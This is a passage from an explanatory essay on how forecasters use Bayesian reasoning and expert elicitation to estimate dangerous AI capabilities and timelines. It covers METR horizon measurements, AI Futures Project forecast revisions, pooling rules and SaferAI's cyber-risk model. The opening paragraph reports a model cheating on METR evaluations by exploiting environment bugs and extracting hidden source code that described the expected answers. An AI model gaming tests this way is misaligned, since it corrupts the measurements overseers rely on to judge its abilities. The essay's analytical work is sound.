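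A measurement can also depend on how the evaluator treats cheating. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, it detected more cheating than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same setup. METR counts exploiting bugs in the test environment or using a strategy that the task forbids as cheating. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. Depending on how METR treated such attempts, it estimated the model's horizon at 11 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours. If the threshold is 167 hours, the lowest estimate leaves the model nearly four doublings short, while the highest puts it over the threshold already. The right treatment depends on what the threshold covers. An assessor of cyber capabilities shouldn't simply mark breaking into a hidden test suite as a failure, because it shows some skill at hacking, but someone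 forecasting whether AI can do honest research probably should.

Scores can also be too low because evaluators haven't drawn out everything a model can do, perhaps for lack of time or good tools. METR (2026) had 10 business days of access for its capability tests of Claude Opus 5.5, another Anthropic model, and used five tasks. In the earlier test example, a failure lowered the probability of being over the threshold from 20% to 3.4%. Now suppose a third of test runs are so badly set up that no model would pass. The pass rate falls from 90% to 60% for models over the threshold and from 30% to 20% for the others, so a pass still has a likelihood ratio of 3 and is as strong evidence as before. But a failure now has a ratio of 0.4/0.8, or 1/2, and lowers the probability only to 11%.

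Evaluators may also test for a precursor, an easier ability that they expect to appear before the dangerous one. If every model over the threshold must have the precursor, failing the test reduces the probability that a model is over the threshold to zero. But suppose 15% of models over the threshold would fail the test, compared with 60% of models below it. The likelihood ratio is then 0.15/0.6, or 1/4, and a failure lowers a 20% probability only to about 6%.

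AI systems don't always acquire abilities in the order people expect. The AI Futures Model places the full automation of coding before matching the best researchers' research taste, meaning their skill at choosing research directions and experiments. In August 2026 Brendan Halstead, one of the forecasters, cited preliminary results from P-Zero Research in which Claude Opus 5 already matched human experts' research taste on that group's tasks. But Newsroom America reports that when METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff considered none of the results useful. Both tests concern research judgement, but they would lead a forecaster to opposite conclusions about which ability comes first.

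### The AI Futures Model from December 2025 to November 2026

The AI Futures Project publishes the reasons for its revisions, so readers can see how much of each change came from new measurements. Its model simulates many possible futures. The original version extrapolated METR's 80% horizon to the level required for an Automated Coder, an AI that could replace a developer's entire coding staff. It also accounted for growth in computing power and staff, and for AI's help with AI research. A later milestone is the Superhuman AI Researcher, an AI that can automate the rest of the research too. The project says that only some of the inputs come from data and the others are intuitive guesses.

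When the December 2025 version replaced an older model, the date for a superhuman coder, a slightly stronger milestone than an Automated Coder, moved about five years later, to December 2031, using Eli Lifland's central inputs. Measured horizons had grown more slowly than the old model predicted, but this accounts for only 0.6 years of the change. About two years come from assuming that AI would speed up research less before it could automate coding, partly because of a bug fix and partly to allow for improvements becoming harder to find. Slower projected growth in computing power and staff added about a year, and including the computing power that experiments need added another.

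The forecasters then adjusted the model's results using their own judgement. For an Automated Coder, Lifland moved his median from late 2030 to mid-2032, mainly to allow for unknown mistakes in the model and possible shortages of training data. Kokotajlo kept the model's median but widened the range on both sides.

New data mattered more in April 2026. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median for an Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's moved from early 2032, by the update's account, to mid-2030. The update lists new horizon measurements for Gemini 3, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, and a switch to METR's revised test suite, which showed a faster trend. After further analysis, Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland shortened his from 5.5 to 4.5.

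Kokotajlo also cut the required 80% horizon from three years to one because Opus 4.6 had impressed him. That removes log₂3, or about 1.6, doublings. At four months per doubling, this shortens the forecast by about six months, which might be a third of the change in his median. His impression was some evidence, but he did not, and could not, derive the new requirement from METR's measurements.

By August 2026 the AI Futures Project considered the uncertainty about the required horizon a serious weakness, and was unsure whether any finite horizon would be enough. It added forecasts based on revenue and on coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. The uplift method assumes that the extra speed, uplift minus one, doubles at a steady rate. Kokotajlo's central estimates were a current uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months, and an uplift of 20 for an Automated Coder.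 The extra speed has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months.

The requirement matters much less with this method. If an Automated Coder needs an uplift of 32 instead of 20, the wait is 25 months. But nobody knows the current uplift very well. Kokotajlo treated 1.04 as roughly a lower bound, based on a METR study, and also considered an Anthropic staff survey that averaged 4. The wait is 44 months starting from 1.04 and 13 months starting from 4. Switching methods mostly replaces uncertainty about the required uplift with uncertainty about the current uplift, which better studies of programmers can at least reduce.

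The three methods gave similar dates, and the forecasts moved only slightly earlier. Kokotajlo took the agreement between the methods as a reason for more confidence. It deserves some weight, but he had chosen the inputs for all three, and the project acknowledged that its forecasters might have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views. The August post also specified that the forecasts assume AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible, which changes what the probability refers to but adds no new evidence about AI.

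The November revision was much larger. After examining Anthropic's internal data for 11 weeks, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed roughly 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) took this to mean that AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast as its historical rate. Even Kokotajlo, whose August forecast was the group's most aggressive, had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November below 4%.

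The project then kept only the simulated futures in which AI had sped up progress by that much. In those futures, the median arrival date for a Superhuman AI Researcher was February 2027. Kokotajlo had previously estimated a 50% chance that it would arrive before 2029. Simpler extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. After considering all these estimates, the forecasters agreed that it would probably arrive during 2027 unless someone deliberately slowed development.

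### Is this Bayesian updating?

A strictly Bayesian forecaster states a prior for every uncertain input and the probability of each possible observation, then changes the forecast only by applying Bayes' rule. Most of the December revision was not Bayesian in this sense. Fixing a bug and adding a missing factor improved the model, but these changes corrected the prior instead of updating it. The April change to the doubling time comes closer because new measurements accounted for much of it, though the forecasters set the new values by judgement.

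In December, Kokotajlo wrote that he had private information pointing to shorter timelines, and that he expected to shorten his forecast in a month or more, after learning more. On a plain reading, this conflicts with conservation of expected evidence, because his December forecast should already have included any change he expected. He could defend waiting if he thought a small move towards earlier dates was likely and a large move towards later dates was possible, but he didn't say so.

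Filtering simulated futures is Bayesian updating in form. All the simulations together represent the prior, and those that match the evidence represent the posterior. The weak point in the November revision is that the project filtered on a 1.7-fold speed-up when it had observed only METR's uncertain estimate of one. Suppose METR would report such a speed-up 60% of the time if it were real and 15% of the time if it weren't. A prior of 4% then rises only to 14%, whereas the filter in effect raises it to 100%. The 60% and 15% are invented, and someone who trusts METR more would end up above 14%. But few outsiders can check how much to trust METR's estimate, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most useful. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes a sceptic who complained that too much was missing from the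 report. Outsiders are therefore updating largely on METR's judgement, much as they would on a specialist's opinion.

METR's report arguably also shouldn't have surprised people so much. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at a little under 50%. He suspects that many people who changed their minds in November were belatedly updating on what Anthropic and OpenAI had already said about their own progress. If so, part of the change they credited to METR's report came from older evidence.

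A reader of the AI Futures Project's August post raised a more basic objection, asking where the starting distribution comes from when the event has never happened. Here it comes mostly from the forecasters' own guesses. Forecasters can apply Bayes' rule to guesses, but the rule can't correct a model that gives almost no probability to what happens. They can guard against this by reserving some probability in advance for the model being wrong. Suppose they give 80% weight to a model in which a speed-up has a 4% chance, and 20% to a second model in which it has a 30% chance. If the speed-up occurs, the weight on the second model rises to 65%.

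The AI Futures Project's forecasters allowed for mistakes in their model informally, mostly by moving their dates later. Lifland did this in both December and August, and Halstead did it in August. If METR's estimate is right, the model's most important mistake was to predict dates that were too late.

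## What do Bayesian methods assume about an expert's estimate?

Bayes' rule applies to one person's probabilities. A forecaster revising his own 20% estimate after a test result needs only clearly defined events and probabilities that are consistent with one another.

Using another person's estimate requires more than using one's own. If a virologist says "20%", the forecaster learns what she reported. To turn her report into a probability for the event, he has to know whether it reflects her real opinion, how often events she rates at 20% happen (her calibration), how closely her errors match those of other experts, and what evidence she used, so that he doesn't count it twice. He also needs a defined event and coherent probabilities, as he would with his own estimate, which makes six requirements in all.

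### A defined event

Bayesian methods assume that an expert's estimate is the probability of a clearly defined event. Jackson and colleagues reproduce a threat scenario from Meta's 2025 safety framework, in which AI automates a complete attack on a well-protected company network for much less than the black-market price "and/or" in a short time. Suppose two experts agree that by next year there is a 40% chance of such an attack being cheap, a 30% chance of it being fast, and a 20% chance of both. One reads "and/or" as "and" and answers 20%, while the other reads it as "or" and answers 50% (40% + 30% − 20%). The average of their answers, 35%, isn't the probability of the scenario under either reading.

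Undefined qualifiers cause a similar problem. Magic's threshold specifies an attacker with the skills of a talented computer science undergraduate, three months and $1 million of computing, but describes the required probability of breaking critical infrastructure only as "a substantial chance", which one expert may take to mean 10% and another 50%. This vagueness also affects the likelihoods, because nobody can estimate how often models over a threshold would pass a test without knowing which models count as over it.

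### Coherence

A set of probabilities is coherent if together they obey the rules of probability. *On the Reconciliation of Probability Assessments* (Lindley, Tversky and Brown, 1978) describes a weather forecaster who gives a 40% chance of rain on the first day and an 80% chance on the second if the first is wet, but only a 20% chance of rain on both. The first two numbers imply a 32% chance of rain on both days (0.4 × 0.8). In a real example from the paper, one co-author estimated the probabilities of another's eventual cause of death as 33% for heart failure, 27% for cancer, 23% for other diseases and 12% for unnatural causes. These cover every possibility but add up to only 95%.

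The best-known argument for coherence comes from the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti, who published it in 1937. He treated a probability as the price at which someone will either buy or sell a bet that pays $1 if the event happens. For a conditional probability, the two sides cancel the bet and return the money if the condition fails. De Finetti proved that prices which break the rules of probability always allow an opponent to put together bets that lose the person money whatever happens, and that prices which obey the rules never do. Against the weather forecaster, an opponent could use these three bets:

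| Opponent's bet | Day 1 dry | Day 1 wet, day 2 dry | Both wet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buys $1 on rain both days, for $0.20 | −$0.20 | −$0.20 | +$0.80 |
| Sells $0.80 on rain on day 1, for $0.32 | +$0.32 | −$0.48 | −$0.48 |
| Sells $1 on rain on day 2 if day 1 is wet, for $0.80 | $0 | +$0.80 | −$0.20 |
| Total | +$0.12 | +$0.12 | +$0.12 |

The certain profit of 12 cents is the gap between 32% and 20%. The forecaster broke the multiplication rule. Bayes' rule follows directly from that rule, because P(A) × P(B given A) and P(B) × P(A given B) both equal the probability of A and B together.

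Leonard Savage, an American statistician, reached a similar result in 1954 without relying on money bets. He showed that anyone whose preferences among gambles meet certain conditions acts as if she had coherent probabilities. Lindley and his co-authors compare one of these conditions to adding the same object to both pans of a balance, which doesn't change which side is heavier. Likewise, if someone thinks A is more probable than B, she should also think "A or C" is more probable than "B or C", as long as C can't happen together with either.

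An expert answering a survey isn't offering to bet, so she won't lose money if her probabilities are incoherent, but anyone who uses them can get conflicting results. In the earlier example, 90% of models over a threshold pass the test, as do 30% of the others. Suppose an expert accepts those rates, gives a 20% prior, and separately says that the next model has a 60% chance of passing. Her prior and the pass rates imply a 42% chance of a pass, and a pass then raises her 20% to 43%. If the forecaster instead divides by her stated 60%, he gets 0.18/0.6, or 30%. Both calculations apply Bayes' rule to her own numbers, and the rule doesn't determine which number she should give up.

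An expert can be coherent and still badly wrong. Coherence also doesn't determine how her estimates combine. If she gives a 50% chance to each of two steps in an attack, she can coherently give any probability from 0 to 50% to both succeeding. Multiplying to get 25% assumes that the steps are independent, which she never said. Touzet and colleagues find that published attempts to quantify AI risk tend to overlook such dependencies.

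Lindley (1990), in *The 1988 Wald Memorial Lectures*, argued that only Bayesian methods make separate statistical analyses fit together, but he accepted that probabilities are hard to assess and called this the most important objection to his view. Part of the difficulty is that asking an expert the same question twice adds little, because she will probably remember her first answer, whereas a surveyor who distrusts a distance can measure it again and average the results.

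### Honest reporting

Experts sometimes have reasons to report numbers they don't believe. A developer's employee may prefer to report a low probability that the company's model is dangerous, while a campaigner may prefer to report a high one. Proper scoring rules are meant to counter this by giving an expert her best expected score when she reports exactly what she believes.

The most widely used is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed for weather forecasts in 1950. If r is the reported probability and x is 1 when the event happens and 0 when it doesn't, the penalty is (x − r)². An expert who believes the probability is p expects a penalty of:

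p(1 − r)² + (1 − p)r² = (r − p)² + p(1 − p)

Only the first term on the right depends on her report, and it is zero when r = p. A penalty equal to the absolute difference between x and r isn't proper. An expert who believes the probability is 20% would expect a penalty of 0.2(1 − r) + 0.8r, which equals 0.2 + 0.6r, so she would minimize it by reporting zero.

The logarithmic score is also proper. Its penalty is minus the logarithm of the probability the expert gave to what happened. The choice between the Brier and logarithmic scores matters for rare disasters. Under the Brier score, an expert who believes 1% but reports 0.01% adds only about a hundredth as much to her expected penalty as one who believes 50% but reports 40%. Under the logarithmic score, she adds nearly twice as much as the other expert.

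A proper scoring rule gives an expert the best expected score for reporting her true belief, but this ensures honesty only if the score is all she cares about. Suppose she earns $1,000 × (1 − Brier penalty), believes that her employer's model has a 20% chance of exceeding a threshold, and reports 5%. The false report costs her 0.15² × $1,000, or $22.50, on average, which is unlikely to outweigh her concern for her career. Offering a single prize for the best forecaster also removes the incentive to be honest, because an exaggerated forecast can improve her chance of winning. For an event that may happen in 2035 or never, nobody can calculate the score for years.

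Dishonesty does less damage when it is predictable. If a forecaster knows that someone always reports half her real probability, he can double it.

### The expert's statement as evidence

That reasoning extends to every kind of error. Morris (1974), in *Decision Analysis Expert Use*, presented what he described as the first theory of using experts that was fully consistent with the Bayesian view. The forecaster treats a stated probability q as evidence, just as he would a specialist's "over" or "not over", with this likelihood ratio:

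likelihood ratio = P(expert says q, if the event happens) / P(expert says q, if it doesn't)

*Methods for Combining Experts' Probability Assessments* uses the term "supra-Bayesian" for the approach in which a forecaster treats an expert's estimate as data and updates on it with Bayes' rule. All the probabilities in the rule are the forecaster's own. The forecaster needs a prior for the event and a judgment of how likely the expert would be to give that estimate if the event were going to happen and if it were not.

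Suppose two experts each say "90%", and the forecaster starts at 20%.

| | Says "90%" when the event happens | Says "90%" when it doesn't | Likelihood ratio | Forecaster's 20% becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert A | 60% of the time | 50% of the time | 1.2 | 23% |
| Expert B | 60% of the time | 5% of the time | 12 | 75% |

Expert A's 90% deserves little weight because she says it almost as often about events that don't happen as about events that do. The number 90 doesn't enter the calculation, so the forecaster would have learned just as much if she had said "very likely" with the same frequencies.

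Lindley and his co-authors worked out a version that covers every possible statement. It uses log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds, so 50% is 0, 73% is 1 and 27% is −1. In their numerical example, the expert's stated log-odds average 1 for events that happen and −1 for events that don't, with a variance of 1.25 around each average. Part of that variance comes from the quality of her judgement and part from her difficulty in putting a belief into numbers. If the statements follow a bell curve, then:

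forecaster's new log-odds = his prior log-odds + 1.6 × her stated log-odds

The multiplier of 1.6 is the gap between the two averages divided by the variance, or 2/1.25. This expert is too cautious, so a forecaster who knows that and starts at 50% should move to 75% when she says 67%. If the variance were 4, the multiplier would be 0.5, and he should move only to 68% when she says 82%.

An expert is calibrated if events to which she gives 70% happen about 70% of the time. Bayesian methods require the forecaster to know the expert's calibration, but it doesn't have to be good. Lindley and his co-authors point out that if it rains on only half the days for which a weather forecaster says 2/3, her statements still carry information, and a listener should read 2/3 as 1/2. An expert who answers every question with the base rate is perfectly calibrated, but her estimates aren't useful because they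 have a likelihood ratio of 1.

Good calibration may also fail to carry over to new questions. Suppose an expert has answered questions on which half the events happened, and she said "90%" nine times as often about events that happened as about events that didn't. Her 90% was right, because even odds times 9 gives odds of 9 to 1, or 90%. Now she answers questions about rare events, of which 5% happen, and she is still nine times as likely to say "90%" about an event that will happen as about one that won't. The odds after hearing "90%" are now 1/19 × 9, or 9/19, which is a probability of 32%. An expert who adjusts for the lower base rate avoids this error, but we can't tell from her record on ordinary questions whether she does. Experts have no record at all on questions about dangerous capabilities that no system has yet reached.

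*Coherent Combination of Experts' Opinions* (Dawid, DeGroot and Mortera, 1995) gives a strict condition under which a forecaster should adopt an expert's probability as his own. It is sufficient that the two once had the same information and the same probabilities for everything relevant, and that the expert has since learned more while the forecaster has learned nothing. Her probability is then what he would have concluded from her evidence. The result concerns the forecaster's opinion of one forecast and doesn't depend on a long-run record.

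In AI forecasting, these conditions rarely hold in full. A developer's staff may have seen unpublished test results that an outside virologist hasn't, while she knows more about laboratory work than they do. If the staff adopted her probability, they would ignore their own evidence. Dawid and colleagues say that someone in this position should treat himself as one more expert and combine the two opinions.

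### How many independent experts are there?

Combining experts' opinions requires knowing how their errors are related. If thirty specialists have read the same METR report and it is misleading, they may all be wrong in the same direction.

Suppose n experts each estimate a quantity, such as how fast time horizons grow. Each estimate has an error with variance v, and the errors of any two experts have correlation r. The variance of a sum is the sum of the n variances plus the n(n − 1) covariances, each equal to rv. Dividing by n² gives the variance of the average:

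variance of the average = v × (1 + (n − 1)r) / n

The average of m independent experts would have variance v/m. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of independent experts:

m = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

Thirty experts whose errors correlate at 0.5 provide as much information as 30/(1 + 29 × 0.5), or about two, independent experts. As the number of experts grows, the equivalent number of independent experts approaches 1/r, where r is the correlation, so at a correlation of 0.5 it never exceeds two.

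| Correlation between errors | 5 experts | 30 experts | 300 experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 30 | 300 |
| 0.1 | 3.6 | 7.7 | 9.7 |
| 0.3 | 2.3 | 3.1 | 3.3 |
| 0.5 | 1.7 | 1.9 | 2.0 |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 |

Clemen and Winkler (1985) showed in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* that dependent sources are equivalent to a smaller number of independent ones. If experts' errors have a correlation of 0.5, surveying 300 experts instead of 30 adds almost no information. Adding a few people who rely on different evidence, and so make different mistakes, would help much more.

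Ignoring the correlation makes a forecaster far too confident. Suppose the forecaster starts with the earlier prior of two doublings a year, with a standard deviation of 0.8, and thirty experts give an average estimate of three, each with a standard error of 1. Treating the experts as independent moves the forecast to 2.95, with a standard deviation of 0.18. If their correlation is 0.5, the forecast should be 2.6, with a standard deviation of 0.53. The mistake can be much worse with yes-or-no answers. If thirty specialists all say "over", and each answer has a likelihood ratio of 4, multiplying the ratios gives 4³⁰, or about a billion billion. If the thirty answers are worth roughly two independent ones, the combined ratio is closer to 16.

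The formula assumes that all the experts are equally accurate and that every pair has the same correlation. When they differ, an expert's best weight can be negative. Suppose two experts' errors have standard deviations of 1 and 2, with a correlation of 0.8. The most accurate weighted average gives the better expert a weight of 1.33 and the worse one a weight of −0.33. The worse expert tends to err in the same direction as the better one, but by more, so the difference between their estimates helps show the direction of the better expert's error. But a forecaster has to know the correlation well to use such weights safely, and thirty experts form 435 pairs. Estimating all those correlations would take many past questions that all the experts answered and whose outcomes are known.

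### Averaging probabilities or averaging odds

Most forecasters combine experts' probabilities into one with a fixed formula, called a pooling rule, instead of building a full model of the experts. The linear pool is a weighted average of the probabilities. For a question with two possible answers, the logarithmic pool is a weighted average of the log-odds. With equal weights, this is the same as taking the geometric mean of the odds.

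Suppose one expert thinks there is a 10% chance that a model is over a threshold, and another thinks there is a 50% chance. A test then produces evidence that both experts agree has a likelihood ratio of 4.

| | Pool, then update | Update, then pool |
|---|---|---|
| Average of probabilities | 30% becomes 63% | 31% and 80% average 55% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 25% becomes 57% | 31% and 80% pool to 57% |

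With the linear pool, the answer depends on whether the test came before or after the pooling. The logarithmic pool gives 57% both ways because multiplying each expert's odds by 4 also multiplies their geometric mean by 4. Statisticians call this property external Bayesianity. *Jeffrey conditioning and external Bayesianity* (Wagner, 2010) traces its study to a 1964 work by Madansky.

This property is attractive for a panel that publishes one number and updates it as results arrive. Without it, two panels with the same members and the same evidence could publish different forecasts just because they met in different weeks. But there are several reasons not to choose a rule for this property alone.

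The linear pool's 63% has a good Bayesian justification. Suppose the forecaster thinks one of the two experts has the right probability but doesn't know which, and that 80% of models over the threshold pass the test while 20% of the others do, which gives the likelihood ratio of 4. The expert at 10% then expects a pass with probability 26%, and the expert at 50% with probability 50%. After a pass, the forecaster should trust the second expert more, so the weights move from 50:50 to 34:66. Averaging the updated opinions with the new weights gives 63%. The 55% comes from keeping the old weights even though the evidence favoured the second expert.

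Unlike the linear pool, the logarithmic pool can also give an answer that depends on how finely the forecaster divides time, which is awkward for forecasts split into years. Suppose two experts forecast when a system will first cross a threshold. One gives 10% to 2027, 40% to 2028 and 50% to later or never. The other gives 40%, 10% and 50%. Both put the chance of a crossing by the end of 2028 at 50%, and pooling those two figures gives 50%. But if the forecaster pools the probabilities for all three periods and then adds the results for 2027 and 2028, the equal-weight logarithmic pool gives only 44%. The linear pool gives 50% either way.

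No rule for pooling a group's opinions has every property people might want. Genest considered two intuitively appealing conditions and found that a pooling rule can meet both only if it ignores everyone's opinion except one person's.

The rules also differ in how they treat extreme opinions. If one expert says 50% and another says 0.1%, the linear pool gives 25% and the geometric mean of odds gives 3%. If the second expert says zero, the geometric mean is zero however many others disagree. That is dangerous if she rounded a small probability down to zero, though reasonable if she has proof that the event can't happen.

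A deeper objection is that neither rule models what the experts know. Genest and Zidek (1986), in *Combining Probability Distributions*, review work on forming a consensus within a group and on using experts to inform someone else. External Bayesianity seems more important for forming a consensus. A decision-maker who has specified how the experts' opinions relate to the event and to one another can calculate a probability directly, and Dawid and colleagues see no reason for the resulting formula to keep the same form when the prior changes. They also show that if the decision-maker would adopt any one expert's probability on its own, a linear pool can't give every expert positive weight. An average of two such opinions varies less than the opinions themselves (unless the experts always agree), but someone with both experts' information should have opinions that vary more.

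### Evidence counted twice

The remaining requirement is that each piece of evidence enters the calculation once. Suppose an expert starts at 20%, reads that a model has passed a test with a likelihood ratio of 3, and moves correctly to 43%. A forecaster asks for her probability and records 43% as a prior. He then updates it on the published test result:

odds of 3/4 × 3 = 9/4, a probability of 69%

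The right answer is still 43%. If the model had failed, with a likelihood ratio of 1/7, the same mistake would have reduced the probability to 0.5% instead of 3.4%. Double counting exaggerates the effect of evidence in either direction, so it can make a dangerous model look safe or cause a false alarm.

Counting the same evidence twice doesn't always move the central estimate, which makes the error harder to notice. Suppose an expert says 30% because she has seen three successes in ten attempts, and the forecaster counts her opinion as ten past cases, as Jackson and colleagues propose. If he then adds the same ten attempts as data, the estimate stays at 30%, but its standard deviation falls from 14 to 10 percentage points even though he has no new evidence.

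The problem also arises when combining two people's opinions. *Combining Expert Judgments*, which builds on Morris's theory, recommends that a decision-maker multiply a calibrated expert's probabilities by his own and rescale the results to add up to 100%. For a single event, this means multiplying the odds. If the forecaster and the expert both say 20%, each gives odds of 1/4, and the product is 1/16, a probability of about 6%. That would be absurd if both had based their estimates on the same report. *Calibration and the Aggregation of Probabilities* makes the related criticism that the rule gives the decision-maker no way to express how his own assessment depends on the expert's.

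Separating shared information from private information shows what is missing. Frederic, Di Bacco and Lad (2012), in *Combining expert probabilities using the product of odds*, use a framework of this kind. Suppose the information that both people have gives odds of s. The forecaster also has private evidence with likelihood ratio a, and the expert has private evidence with likelihood ratio b, unrelated to his. His odds are s × a and hers are s × b. Multiplying them gives s² × a × b, which counts the shared information twice, so the correct formula is:

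combined odds = his odds × her odds / s

The table applies it to two people who both say 20%.

| Probability from shared information alone | What each learned privately | Combined probability |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | Evidence for the event | 36% |
| 20% | Nothing | 20% |
| 50% | Evidence against the event | 6% |

Two expert estimates of 20% can justify a combined probability anywhere from 6% to 36%, depending on how the experts arrived at them. Averaging the estimates, whether as probabilities or as odds, gives 20% in every case.

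To choose between these answers, the forecaster has to find out what each person already knew. Ideally, every expert would give the forecaster all her data and background knowledge, and he would do the updating himself. Dawid and colleagues think this is almost always impossible, because there is too much data, companies keep some of it confidential, and experts often can't identify the basis for their intuitive opinions.

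## How are estimates collected and built into risk models?

Experts can rarely share everything they know, but a forecaster can control what they read before estimating, whether they answer alone, and which numbers they have to state. Structured procedures for doing this are called expert elicitation. Four are well established, and they differ in which of the six requirements they do most to meet.

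### Four protocols

Researchers at the RAND Corporation developed the Delphi method in the 1950s to forecast military technology. A coordinator sends every expert the same questionnaire, and each answers alone. The coordinator then shares the reasons people gave and a summary of their answers, typically the median and the range of the middle half, and asks everyone to answer again. This continues until the answers stop changing much. Delphi mainly helps experts answer honestly, because they don't learn who said what. An employee can contradict her boss or a famous professor without anyone knowing. The experts also make their first estimates without influencing one another. Later rounds weaken that advantage, because people who have seen the median tend to move towards it. A narrow spread at the end may come from new information or just from conformity.

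IDEA stands for investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate. Experts study the question and make private estimates, discuss them with a facilitator, and then make new private estimates, which the coordinator combines. They don't have to agree. The discussion helps most with defining the event, because experts who read the question differently usually find out when they compare reasons. For each quantity, experts give four numbers: the lowest plausible value, the highest plausible value, a best guess, and their confidence that the truth lies between the two limits. People who have to give a 90% range usually make it too narrow. Letting them choose the range and then say how confident they are in it is supposed to reduce this overconfidence.

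The statisticians Tony O'Hagan and Jeremy Oakley developed SHELF, the Sheffield Elicitation Framework. The experts start with a shared dossier of evidence. Each then privately gives a plausible range, a median and two quartiles. She thinks there is a 25% chance that the true value is below the lower quartile and a 25% chance that it is above the upper one. A facilitator fits a curve to each expert's numbers and shows all the curves to the group. After a discussion, the group agrees on one distribution that a rational, impartial observer might hold after listening to them. The fitted curves help keep each expert's estimates coherent, because she can see what her numbers imply about values she wasn't asked for and revise her numbers. The dossier and the single final distribution also make it harder to count evidence twice. The main danger is that a persuasive expert or the facilitator influences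 the result too much.

Cooke's Classical Model, named after the mathematician Roger Cooke, measures experts' calibration instead of trying to improve it. The experts answer the questions of interest and a set of seed questions, often ten or more, whose answers the analyst knows but they don't. For each question, an expert gives a low value that she thinks the true answer has a 5% chance of falling below, a median, and a high value that she thinks it has a 5% chance of exceeding. If she is well calibrated, about 5% of the true answers will fall below her low values, 45% between her low values and medians, 45% between her medians and high values, and 5% above her high values. The table shows two invented experts who answered ten seed questions.

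| | Below low value | Low value to median | Median to high value | Above high value | Calibration score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected | 0.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 0.5 | |
| Expert A | 1 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 0.83 |
| Expert B | 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 0.002 |

The score is roughly the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly by chance. The analyst calculates it by adding up count × ln(count/expected) over the four columns, doubling the total, and comparing the doubled total with a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom. The doubled total is 0.9 for Expert A and 15 for Expert B.

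An expert's weight is her calibration score multiplied by an information score, which rewards narrow ranges. If her calibration score is below a cut-off, her weight is zero. The analyst then takes a weighted average of the experts' distributions. Expert B can't make up for her low calibration score by giving narrow ranges, because information scores tend to differ by much less than the factor of about 400 between these two calibration scores.

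Good seed questions are hard to find for dangerous AI capabilities. An analyst could ask about unpublished test results from existing models, but an expert who predicts those well may still be wrong about an ability that no system has yet. None of the four protocols, in its usual form, estimates how strongly the experts' errors are correlated. This is a serious gap because, when the correlation is strong, thirty experts can provide only as much information as two independent ones.

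### SaferAI's method, from scenario to damage estimate

In December 2025 SaferAI, an organisation that researches AI risk management, published a method for building expert estimates into a risk model. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) explains the method's six steps, and *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies them to nine kinds of cyberattack.

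The method begins with a choice of scenarios. An attack needs an actor, a target and a method of attack, and SaferAI's categories allow about 560 combinations. It kept nine, favouring attacks that already happen often and those where it expected AI to make a difference. For each scenario it then estimates:

expected damage per year = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

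In an invented example, 100 groups each make 20 attempts a year, 5% of the attempts succeed, and each success does $500,000 in damage, for a total of $50 million a year. If AI raised all four numbers by half, the damage would be about five times as high, because 1.5⁴ is about 5.1.

The chance of success comes from splitting the attack into steps, such as getting into a network and then moving through it. SaferAI takes these from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' behaviour with 14 broad categories. It assumes that every step in the model has to succeed, so the probabilities multiply:

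P(success) = P(step 1) × P(step 2, given step 1) × P(step 3, given step 2) × …

Smaller steps are easier to match to a test of AI ability. But Murray and colleagues warn in the methodology paper that experts judging a narrow step may each imagine a different way of doing it, so the product of their estimates may not describe any real attack. Another weakness of the formula is that an expert who estimates step 3 assumes only that step 2 succeeded. That is enough if nobody can reach step 3 without completing both earlier steps, but real attackers repeat steps and change their order.

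SaferAI first estimates all these numbers for a world in which attackers get no real help from AI. This baseline comes mostly from incident reports and other records, and a specialist reviews it. To test whether such a review catches mistakes, Murray and colleagues altered three of the 12 probabilities in one scenario before sending it to a reviewer. He disagreed with all three, but he knew in advance that some figures might be false. One altered figure may still have influenced him. The team had raised it from 50% to 85%, and he called it "a little high" and suggested 60%.

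SaferAI uses two public benchmarks to bring AI into the model. Cybench consists of 40 security puzzles, ranked by how long the fastest human team took to solve them. BountyBench uses real software flaws from programmes that pay people for reporting them. The experts see five tasks of increasing difficulty from a benchmark. For each task, they assume it is the hardest one an AI system can reliably solve, meaning more than nine times in ten, and that the attackers have full access to that system. They then estimate the chance of success at a particular step. Each answer is a conditional forecast, a probability that assumes some other event has happened, in this case a benchmark result that people can check.

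SaferAI next fits a curve to each answer. For probabilities it uses the beta distribution, as Davidson did for AGI. Suppose an expert's best guess is 30% and she is 80% confident that the true value is between 15% and 50%. A beta distribution with parameters 4 and 8 fits this well, because it peaks at 30% and has 82% of its probability inside her range. Its average is 4/12, or 33%, slightly higher than her best guess because her range extends further above 30% than below it.

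For quantities without a natural upper limit, such as the number of attackers, SaferAI uses a related curve called PERT. If the curve runs from a to b and peaks at the best guess, m, its average is (a + 4m + b)/6. With limits of 100 and 900 and a best guess of 200, the average is 300.

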